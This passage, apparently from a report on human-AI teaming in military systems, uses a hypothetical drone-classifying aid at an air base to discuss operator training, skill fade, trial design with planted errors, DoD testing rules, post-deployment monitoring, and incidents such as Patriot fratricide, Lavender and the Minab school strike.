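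This casts doubt on any course that consists mainly of a lecture on the system's limits. Practising a better routine helped these teams recover from the agent's mistakes, but knowing that it makes mistakes didn't. However, there were only 30 teams, and their task was to cooperate with an agent, not to check hundreds of labels. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) summarises a 2025 experiment on search and rescue with a robot in which, similarly, structured learning exercises improved people's understanding of their robot partner without necessarily improving the team's performance.

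Evidence that military education helps is weaker. The West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than civilians did, but they were also more sceptical about AI's accuracy. After the task, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more civilians agreed than disagreed. Good training could explain this difference, but so could differences in who applies to West Point.

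### Skill fade and juniors who never learn

*Skill fade* is the loss of an ability through lack of use. The base's operators are at risk because the aid does the identifying for them all year, yet they need the skill most when the aid fails. The clearest evidence of skill fade comes from outside the armed forces.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that operators at the base will remember which buttons to press for longer than how to judge a doubtful contact.

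Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the decline came within months. But the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

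Refresher training can't restore a skill that junior operators never learned. An operator who joins the base after the aid arrives may never identify a drone without it. The nearest evidence is from schools. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary-school students an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. The students did much better while they had it, but once it was taken away, they scored 17% lower than classmates who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

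The damage may take years to show, since the juniors can rely on senior operators who learned unaided until those operators retire. The base could require new operators to qualify on recorded contacts without the aid before they use it, and retest them regularly. Using recordings is safer than switching off the aid during a live shift. It isn't clear how often operators need retesting, so the base could start with monthly tests and lengthen the gap until scores begin to drop.

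### Learning on both sides

*Co-learning* means that the operator and the AI both change as they work together. The operator learns where the AI fails, and the AI learns from the operator's corrections.

Maathuis and Cools built a mathematical model of this for military operations. It tracks human expertise, the AI's competence, shared situation awareness, trust, mental workload and the authority that the AI has. For example, authority changes at this rate:

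*0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty*

The model's one test case is a hypothetical cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences, which share networks with hospitals. A planner and an AI have an hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. For the first half-hour, both of them learn, and trust grows. Trust then collapses, and the AI's authority drops steeply. The plan's score is acceptable for only 44% of the hour, so the model's output is to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

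Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, but they tested only whether it behaves as they expected, without human planners or a real AI that learned. They chose the starting values and the weights, and some of the choices look odd. They say authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with their starting values for trust (0.40) and shared awareness (0.25), authority would still rise slightly if uncertainty went from 0.35 to 1. The model may help researchers decide what to measure in a trial with people. It does not yet give a project team a reason to let a fielded aid learn from its operators, which would also make training harder because the aid's behaviour would keep changing.

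### Trust, doctrine and permissions in the US Air Force

Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI* that getting airmen comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The US Air Force was working on all three in 2026.

The Department of the Air Force (2026) promised in its April AI strategy to give everyone basic AI literacy, with higher tiers that include managing agents. It wants staff to be able to monitor and evaluate AI as well as use it. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) reported that in May the service was still finalising the content and hadn't disclosed a start date. A RAND study then proposed certificates that people could build up over time, according to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026). General literacy is useful, but it won't teach operators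 the weaknesses of a particular system, such as a classifier that fails on gulls at dusk.

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Search reviewed them and still sees a gap in doctrine on how to judge surprises.

Permissions depend on what the software controls. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, told the AFA panel that *flight autonomy* covers basics such as taking off and avoiding crashes, while *mission autonomy* chooses tactics within those limits. The pilot decides what the aircraft should do, and a human makes any decision to use lethal force. A June presidential memorandum also calls for autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command", according to War on the Rocks. Helfrich hopes to update mission autonomy overnight or between flights. A pilot's experience could then be out of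 date the next day, so pilots would need at least a short briefing and a few practice runs on the changes in each update.

The service is building trust in steps, through simulation, test flights and then large exercises. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall recommends a similar approach in Stassis (2026), *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*. Helfrich's programme also debriefs pilots in a simulator that shows which inputs led to each command. This looks like the most useful part because pilots can question the reasoning. He added that pilots wanted less information on their displays as they got used to the aircraft, which may mean that they had learned what matters or that they had stopped checking.

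Much of the public discussion is about persuading people to use and trust AI. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Pentagon poster that reads "I want YOU to use AI". In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), the technology chief of an anti-drone weapons company calls for building airmen's trust, and wants people eventually to start the system and step outside the loop. On the AFA panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey compared military AI to a navigation app that drivers second-guess until ignoring it has gone badly 10 or 15 times. Unlike a driver, who finds out the same day whether the app was right, an analyst who approves a target may never find out, so months of use can build trust without teaching the analyst how reliable the system is.

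Persuasion raises acceptance of everything, while good training raises it for correct outputs and lowers it for wrong ones. Suppose an aid produces 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and the base tries two courses:

| After the course | Correct labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: operators see mostly successes | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Practice: operators work with many wrong labels | 18 | 2 | 20 |

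With these invented figures, persuasion produces fewer mistakes overall, and it might be the better course for sorting spare parts. But at the base, it lets through three times as many wrong labels, and a single score for "trust" or "use" would not show this increase.

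## Testing the human-AI team

If the air base tested only its drone-classifying aid, it couldn't tell which of those two courses its operators had taken. A supplier can test the model without an operator by running it on recorded contacts and counting the correct answers. The base needs that figure because it shows how many errors the operators have to deal with. But it doesn't show how many wrong labels get past them, how many correct ones they change, or what they do when the aid stops working during an attack.

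### People alone, AI alone and both together

Suppose the base tests the aid alone, operators alone, and the team on the same 200 contacts, 10 of them hostile. The figures for the aid and the team come from the earlier example of one reviewer checking an aid that is 95% accurate. The figures for operators alone are invented.

| Who classifies | Hostile drones missed | False alarms | Total errors |
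|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Aid alone | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Operators with the aid | 1.45 | 2.85 | 4.3 |

The operators make about 80% fewer errors with the aid than without it, but the aid alone misses fewer hostile drones than the team does. A trial that only compared operators with and without the aid would not show this, and would look like a success. The error total also gives a missed attack drone the same weight as a false alarm, which few commanders would do.

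Many experiments suggest that human-AI teams often do worse than their stronger member working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of these experiments. To compare studies that scored performance differently, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a five-point advantage.

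On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The combinations showed losses on decision-making tasks and larger gains on content-creation tasks. They also gained where people were stronger than the AI and lost where the AI was stronger. A plausible reason for those last losses is that people who overrule a mostly accurate AI are usually wrong.

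Most of the AI in those experiments is now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The studies are almost entirely different, but the pattern is the same:

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly non-generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
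| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the newer studies, AI alone outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two were about level in creative tasks. Teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is mildly encouraging for a design like the base's, which gives the aid and the duty officer separate jobs. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

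Neither average predicts how a particular military system will perform, because results varied widely between studies. The 2026 analysis left out simple classifiers, so the older one is probably more relevant to the base's aid. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, because the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. "The better of people or AI" is a demanding standard when policy requires a person to make the decision anyway.

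Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which may be the most useful finding for a project team. The other 91% could show that AI helped people, but not whether the team did better than the AI alone. Running the aid alone on the test recordings takes the base very little effort, so there is no good reason to leave it out. If the team scores worse than the aid, the base should find out which contacts the operators are getting wrong and reconsider how the work is divided, but it doesn't have to remove the operators.

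### Planning the trial

The project team should write the test plan, including the pass marks, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the team could too easily choose pass marks that fit the results.

The participants should match the target audience description. For the base, they should be operators from the night roster, including some who have just qualified, with the same training that everyone else will get. The supplier's demonstrators are unsuitable because they know the aid too well. Volunteers are also a doubtful choice because they may like AI more than their colleagues do.

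Test conditions should come from the context of use. The operators should work late in a night shift, with the radio on and both screens running, and the trial should include the worst ten minutes as well as the quiet hours. A live trial better tests how the radar and camera perform in real dust. A simulator is safer for testing a mass attack, and it lets testers replay exactly the same attack for another crew.

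The recordings must not have been used to train the aid. The US DoD's test manual (2024) requires an independent test set that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. The set should include unfamiliar examples and allow for misleading inputs. For the base, an unfamiliar example might be a drone model that appeared after the supplier finished training the aid.

The aid may not make enough mistakes during a trial, so testers have to plant some. Wrong labels are only one kind of failure:

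| Planted failure | What a good crew does |
|---|---|
| A gull at dusk, labelled hostile | Corrects the label before the duty officer acts |
| An attack drone, labelled harmless with high confidence | Spots it on camera and corrects the label |
| A position that is 20 seconds old | Notices its age and gets a new one |
| A label that changes each time the drone turns | Tells the duty officer that the label is doubtful |
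| Labels that freeze without warning | Switches to the manual procedure |

Testers may tell operators that the trial includes failures, but not when they will occur. If wrong labels arrive every minute, operators will look harder than they would on an ordinary shift, and the measured catch rate will be too high. In some sessions, errors should therefore be about as rare as in real use.

Each operator should do some sessions with the aid and some without it, using different recordings of similar difficulty. Half the operators should start with the aid, because if everyone worked unaided first, any improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the aid. If the base already has an older system, the test should also compare the new aid with the system it will replace.

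### What to measure

*Correct acceptance* is the share of the aid's correct labels that operators leave alone. *Correct rejection* is the share of its wrong labels that they fix. A test needs both measures. If 190 labels are correct and 10 are wrong, an operator who accepts them all scores 100% on correct acceptance and 0% on correct rejection, but ends the shift with 95% of contacts labelled correctly. The base already has a pass mark of 90% for correct rejection, and it might also limit operators to changing 2% of the correct labels.

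*Time* should run from when the aid shows a label until the checked label reaches the duty officer. The share of checks that finish in time is more informative than the average. If half the checks take 5 seconds and half take 25, the average is 15 seconds, which is within the 17.5 seconds the operator has for a single drone, but half the checks are too late.

For *workload*, testers commonly use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that the psychologists Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a session, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version they also compare the six scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and choose which of each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight:

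*Workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15*

Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings. Either way, a score of 60 means little alone, so the base should compare it with the same operators' score without the aid. It should also collect ratings straight after the busiest ten minutes, because a rating at the end of an eight-hour shift may not reflect the only part that was too hard. Counting the radio calls that operators fail to answer would give a check that doesn't depend on their opinion.

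*Situation awareness* is harder to observe. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley devised in the 1980s, works in a simulator:

1. Testers stop the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, and blank the screens.
2. They ask about the situation at that moment. At the base they might ask where the friendly drones are, which contact is a threat, and which will reach the fence first.
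3. They compare the answers with the simulator's record and then restart the session.

The three questions cover perceiving, understanding and anticipating, so wrong answers help testers locate the problem. An operator who knows where every drone is but not which will arrive first may need a better display of speed and heading. However, the method interrupts the work, and nobody can use it in a real attack. Operators who are questioned repeatedly also learn what the testers will ask next.

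*Recovery after failure* needs a timeline rather than a single score. Suppose the labels freeze at 02:10:00, the operator notices at 02:10:40, and the manual procedure is running at 02:11:30. In the base's example, a drone arrives 60 seconds after detection, so one that the radar picked up as the labels froze would reach the base before the manual procedure was running. The testers should record how long the crew took to notice the failure and then to switch, what it missed in between, and how long it took to return to its normal unaided performance.

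Many trials also ask participants how much they trust the system. The answers can help explain a result, such as why one operator rejected nearly every label, but they can't show whether the trust was justified. If average trust rises from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, operators may have learned that the aid is good, or they may have stopped noticing its errors. An average also hides a crew in which half trust the aid too much and half too little. People don't always act on their answers, so testers should look at what they do. In at least one DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter jets, recounted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

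### How many planted errors are enough

To check the base's 90% requirement, suppose testers plant *n* errors and allow no misses. If operators really catch 90%, and each catch is independent of the others, their chance of a perfect score is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, the testers want that chance to be no more than 5%:

*0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9) = 28.4*

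The base therefore needs to plant 29 errors, and the operators must catch all of them to pass. For a 99% catch rate, the same formula gives 298.1, so the base would need to plant 299. Here 95% confidence means that operators who fall short of the required rate would pass by luck no more than one time in 20.

The 90% applies separately to false alarms and missed drones, so the base needs 29 of each, or 58 in all. Testers would have to plant these errors, because at 95% accuracy the aid misses a hostile drone only about once every two shifts, and 29 real misses would take about 58 shifts. If they limit planted errors to one contact in 20, they need 1,160 contacts, or nearly six shifts' worth.

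A test that allows no misses is short, but it fails many good crews. Operators who really catch 95% have only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer and longer, while still giving operators at 90% no more than a one-in-20 chance of passing:

| Misses allowed | Planted errors of each kind | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
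| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |

The test team must choose a row before the trial. If it starts with 29, sees one miss and then extends the test to 46, it gives a poor crew a second chance to pass, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

All these figures assume independent trials, but 29 trials on one operator aren't independent, because the same person brings the same eyesight, training and habits to each. Suppose half the base's operators catch 98% of errors and half catch 70%. The average is 84%, so the base should fail. If the testers pick one of the better operators, that person has a 56% chance of a perfect score. A test of one randomly chosen operator would therefore pass the base about 28% of the time, far more than the intended 5%. With 29 different operators and one error each, the chance of passing falls to 0.6%.

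Few bases have 29 operators to spare. The base needs 12 people to staff its two seats if each operator also gets time to practise, and the testers could give each of them 10 errors of one kind. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is equivalent to by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, the 120 trials are equivalent to roughly 43 independent ones. That is enough for the test that allows no misses but slightly too few for the test that allows one. The base won't know *ρ* beforehand, so it should plan for more trials than the formula suggests.

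Testing each of the 12 operators separately needs 12 × 29 = 348 planted errors of each kind. Even if every operator caught 99% of errors on average, the chance that all 12 would pass first time is only about 3%. It is better to use individual results to find operators who do much worse than the rest and learn why.

Trials can depend on each other for other reasons. Twenty trials that reuse the same gull are closer to one independent trial than to 20. Operators who finish early may warn the next shift about the planted errors, and an operator who has just spotted one will probably look harder for the next ten minutes. Testers should vary the errors and leave gaps between them.

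### What American testers have to do

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four frameworks for testing AI. They cover the model, human systems integration (HSI), integration with other systems, and use in realistic operations. Under the HSI framework, testers examine human factors such as users' trust, their mental workload and the AI's transparency (CDAO, 2024). The office described the frameworks as a first step towards more detailed guidance. Its announcement was still online in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the office still expects programmes to use them.

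The duties in the December 2024 manual are firmer. It covers *operational testing*, which checks whether a system works for its military users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate the human-machine team as well as the model, and every test strategy must include a plan for doing so. The DoD lists eight matters for testers to evaluate under human-machine integration, which fall into four groups:

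| Group | What testers evaluate | Example at the base |
|---|---|---|
| The work | What the system and its people have to do, and what could stop them; accuracy, unintended actions and response time | How often hostile drones reach the duty officer with the right label |
| Ease of use | The interface; the instructions and support that users receive | Whether a new operator can correct a label without help |
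| Understanding | Whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside its normal limits; whether they have confidence in it | Whether operators expect more errors in snow |
| The team | Whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour; whether the teaming is effective and suitable | Whether operators catch planted errors |

This is a good list with some odd wording. It defines workload as how much work the *system* can handle, so a tester who took this literally could count contacts per hour without checking whether the operator was overwhelmed. Another item covers whether users have confidence in the system, but whether that confidence matches the system's reliability is more important. Still, the item on unexpected behaviour would support a test with planted errors.

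The manual appears to be in force. The instruction it implements dates from the same day, and the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows no replacement up to April 2026. But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It therefore doesn't cover the chatbots and agents on GenAI.mil.

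Testing of the team should also start before the operational stage. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testing, recommends covering human systems integration (HSI), calibrated trust and human-machine teaming early enough to avoid costly rework.

Congress has ordered a new framework with a narrower focus. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives a Pentagon team until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing AI models, and requires the department to assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework must cover areas including performance, testing, ethics and security, but the law doesn't mention the people who use the models. One requirement for a major system is at least 500 users a year. With 12 operators at each base, the drone aid would need to be at 42 bases to reach that number with operators alone.

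The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing may not have time to enforce these rules. It had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173 in a year. These figures come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. GAO also found that the office's reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

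The CDAO is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the CDAO's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The Pentagon's leaders want testing to take less time. Their January 2026 AI strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department should eliminate "blockers", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, which might include parts of the test manual. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, and the base's six shifts of contacts would fit easily into a month, but a programme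 manager in a hurry could also save time by testing only the model.

A programme that does test the team has to settle the size of the trial with its own service. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy engineering officer's account of how the services buy AI, found that each service's test authority sets its own sample sizes and its own threshold for sufficient evidence. Another service has no obligation to accept the result. (The lack of official pass marks is a wider problem.)

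### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They are among the few public attempts to compare military crews with and without AI.

DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this without AI, then spent two weeks building and adjusting tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, crews worked with and without the tools, and the organisers measured speed and the number and quality of options.

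Two public accounts of the results differ. One is an official news story, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The other comes from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer whose team led the series, in an interview with The War Zone:

| | Official story | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the software | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds |
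| Time for people | No figure | About 16 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as people alone | 10, against 3 from people |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par" with people | Not always viable |

As an example of a bad option, Claude said the software had proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He expected to need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future.

The counts of options are hard to reconcile. According to the Department of War, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That would be 100 times as many as the three from a human crew, while the other figures are 30 times and Claude's three or so times. The accounts may be counting different things, such as everything the software generated and the shortlist a crew saw. The claims about quality can both be true, since crews working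 alone also propose plans that don't work.

Neither account reports how long a crew with AI took to reach a sound decision. If an officer needs a minute to check each of 10 options, the whole job takes a little over 10 minutes, which is faster than 16 minutes but much slower than 8 seconds. Checking 300 options at the same pace would take five hours, so past a certain number, extra options become a burden unless the software ranks them well. The Air Force's human performance researchers collected data on workload and teaming that would help here, but the official story gives no figures.

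In DASH 3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had the broader task of planning whole courses of action, such as routing a bomber and arranging its refuelling and protection. The software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article by Henley, reports that 97% of the best systems' plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans.

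The gap is large, but it compares the best machines with typical people. A fairer comparison would use the typical system or the best crew. Henley doesn't report how many plans the judges scored or how they decided what was viable. The figures also describe the software's plans before anyone had reviewed them, so they compare people alone with AI alone. They leave out the results for the two together and the number of bad plans that crews accepted.

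The organisers observed no *hallucinations*, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. That is an improvement if the monitoring was thorough. But the bad option that Claude described in DASH 2 depended on the weather, which the DASH 3 simulator couldn't fully include. Staff added its effects by hand, such as airfield closures or delays. DASH 3 might therefore never have tested for a mistake like sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

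One American participant told Henley that she had begun as a sceptic, and that she came to trust the system more after seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions". Her reaction is reasonable if she could tell what was missing from those outputs. Planting an error in them would have shown whether she could.

The Air Force planned another series of sprints for 2026, with the first due early in the year. Testers would learn more by mixing a few unusable plans in with the good ones and counting how often crews chose them than by comparing speeds again.

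## Monitoring systems in use and learning from incidents

The results of even a well-designed trial go out of date as the supplier retrains the drone-classifying aid, the enemy buys a different drone, and operators who checked every label during the trial get used to the aid being right. The air base therefore has to keep measuring the human-AI team once the aid is in use. It should plan these measurements before the first shift, because it can't later recover data that the software didn't record.

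### What to record and what to watch

For each contact, the log should hold:

- the aid's label and confidence score, and the software version
- the sensor data and database records behind the label, with their dates
- what the operator had on screen, what they opened and how long they took
- the operator's response and the duty officer's decision
- what the contact turned out to be.

The last item is the hardest to fill in, since most contacts fly away and nobody learns what they were. A second person could review recordings of 20 contacts each shift, picked at random from the 181 or so that the aid labels harmless. If the aid misses one hostile drone every two shifts, the reviewer would find a miss about every 18 shifts, or every six days with three shifts a day. That is slow, but an ordinary log might never reveal the miss.

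The *override rate*, here the share of alarms that operators overturn, is much easier to collect but also easy to misread. With the base's earlier figures it starts at 40%, and it could fall to 20% for two very different reasons:

| Per shift | Original aid, alert operators | Better aid, alert operators | Original aid, inattentive operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 19 | 11.4 | 19 |
| Alarms overturned | 7.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
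| Override rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| False alarms left | 2.85 | 0.57 | 6.65 |

The last two columns have the same override rate, but the inattentive operators fail to catch nearly 12 times as many false alarms. Fewer alarms overall could suggest a better aid, but a quiet week would look similar. To tell the cases apart, the base needs to plant errors or check recordings.

The override rate is still useful as a warning that something has changed. If operators normally overturn 7.6 alarms a shift and the alarms are independent, they would overturn 17 or more by chance only about once in 450 shifts, and one or none about once in 230. A count of 17 or more suggests that the aid has developed a fault, while a count of one or none suggests that nobody is checking the alarms. A flock of gulls can also cause a burst of false alarms, so the base should look at the recordings before concluding that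 the software is at fault. A slow decline won't cross either limit on a single night and will show up only in weekly averages.

*Near misses* are errors that could have done harm but didn't, either by luck or because someone stepped in. At the base, the duty officer might be about to order jamming when a pilot radios that the drone is friendly. Near misses are more common than accidents, and people can learn from them without anyone being harmed. But operators have to report them, and they won't if they are punished for it. American civil aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that offers people who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties.

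### When to retest and when to stop

Changes outside the software can make a test result invalid just as an update can:

| What changed | Example at the base | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retrains the aid | The old test recordings and every logged incident, then a session with operators |
| Data | A new attack drone appears, or a flight-plan feed stops updating | Recordings from the new conditions, and what the aid does with missing data |
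| Task | A neighbouring unit starts using the labels | The division of work and the human control, as well as accuracy |
| People | Half the night roster leaves | Planted errors with the new operators |

The third row is easy to miss because nobody installs anything.

The base also needs a way to stop using the aid. Somebody on every shift must have the authority to suspend it without asking permission, and the crew must have practised the manual procedure recently enough to take over. The team should agree in advance what triggers a suspension, such as two friendly drones labelled hostile within an hour, and what evidence is needed to switch the aid back on. Otherwise a commander who is short of staff will press to resume using it, probably before anyone has found the fault.

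### Patriot and Aegis

By 2003, the US Army's Patriot system could shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles almost entirely by itself. During the invasion of Iraq that year, one Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. Another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

Patriot's software used fixed rules and was not trained on data. The Tornado's flight path met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found these criteria too broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

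The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to act. The system had sent the aircraft a query to check whether it was friendly and received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's main communications gear was still in transit, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

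In the second case, the people involved may not have realised that they were about to fire. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had operated Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many flights, even a very low error rate was likely to lead to Patriot hitting a friendly aircraft eventually. Recording incidents is of little use if known problems can go unfixed for years. The task force noted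 that the weakness in identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on many US Navy warships, which does a similar job. According to CSET, the Army tended to trust the automation by default, while the Navy trained its crews to stay in charge and to choose how much automation each situation needed. The comparison supports the view that doctrine and training affect how people use a machine as much as the machine's design does.

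CSET's comparison can't show how much each factor matters, because the services also operate in different surroundings. A ship's crew works together for months around a shared set of screens, while a Patriot battery may sit alone in a desert with a broken radio link. Serious mistakes have happened on Aegis ships too. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, rejected a correct identification. In December 2024, after CSET had published its comparison, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected safely.

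### Lavender and the Israeli military's reply

The two sides disagree about both what Lavender is and how people used it. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It describes software that scored most people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and that, at its peak, had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

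According to the officers, the army approved general use after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The known errors included police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. The officers said their own review often consisted of checking that the target was a man.

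One officer also said that the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the threshold. A 90% result at one threshold doesn't apply to a lower one, because lowering the threshold adds names that the software scored lower. Each change of threshold would have required a new sample.

In the officers' account, commanders also accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often bombed people in their homes at night. Many civilians would have died under those rules even if the list had contained no errors.

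The Israeli military replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two descriptions of the software may differ less than they seem to, because a database that combines sources and ranks people could fit both. They conflict directly on whether analysts really checked. A log of what each analyst opened, and for how long, would do much to resolve that conflict, but no such log is public.

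### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. The school's block also contained buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

Reports differ on how many people were killed. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives at least 175 dead, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives at least 165 civilians. A Bloomberg investigation in September put the number of children killed at 123 or more. Most of these figures are minimums, so several could be correct at once.

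The Pentagon has not published its review. Bloomberg's account of it, which cites officials involved, is the most detailed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays that account in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. The headline goes further than the findings, which list several causes:

- **Old intelligence.** US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a system with no connection to the main database.
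- **Old imagery.** Walls separating the school from the base appear to have been finished by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm staff by about 90%, and none of those who remained reviewed the site before the strike.
- **Reliance on Maven.** Staff used the targeting system to do in minutes work that had taken hours. Some expected it to flag stale intelligence, and it didn't.

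Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarises the findings similarly. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. The programme behind those posts began in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The administration ended the programme in 2025.

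US officials have confirmed much less in public:

| Question | Reporting on the unpublished review | Official or company statements |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | The United States | CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack |
| Why? | Old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts, reliance on Maven | President Trump called old intelligence or a mistake "possible" and doubted that any report could be conclusive |
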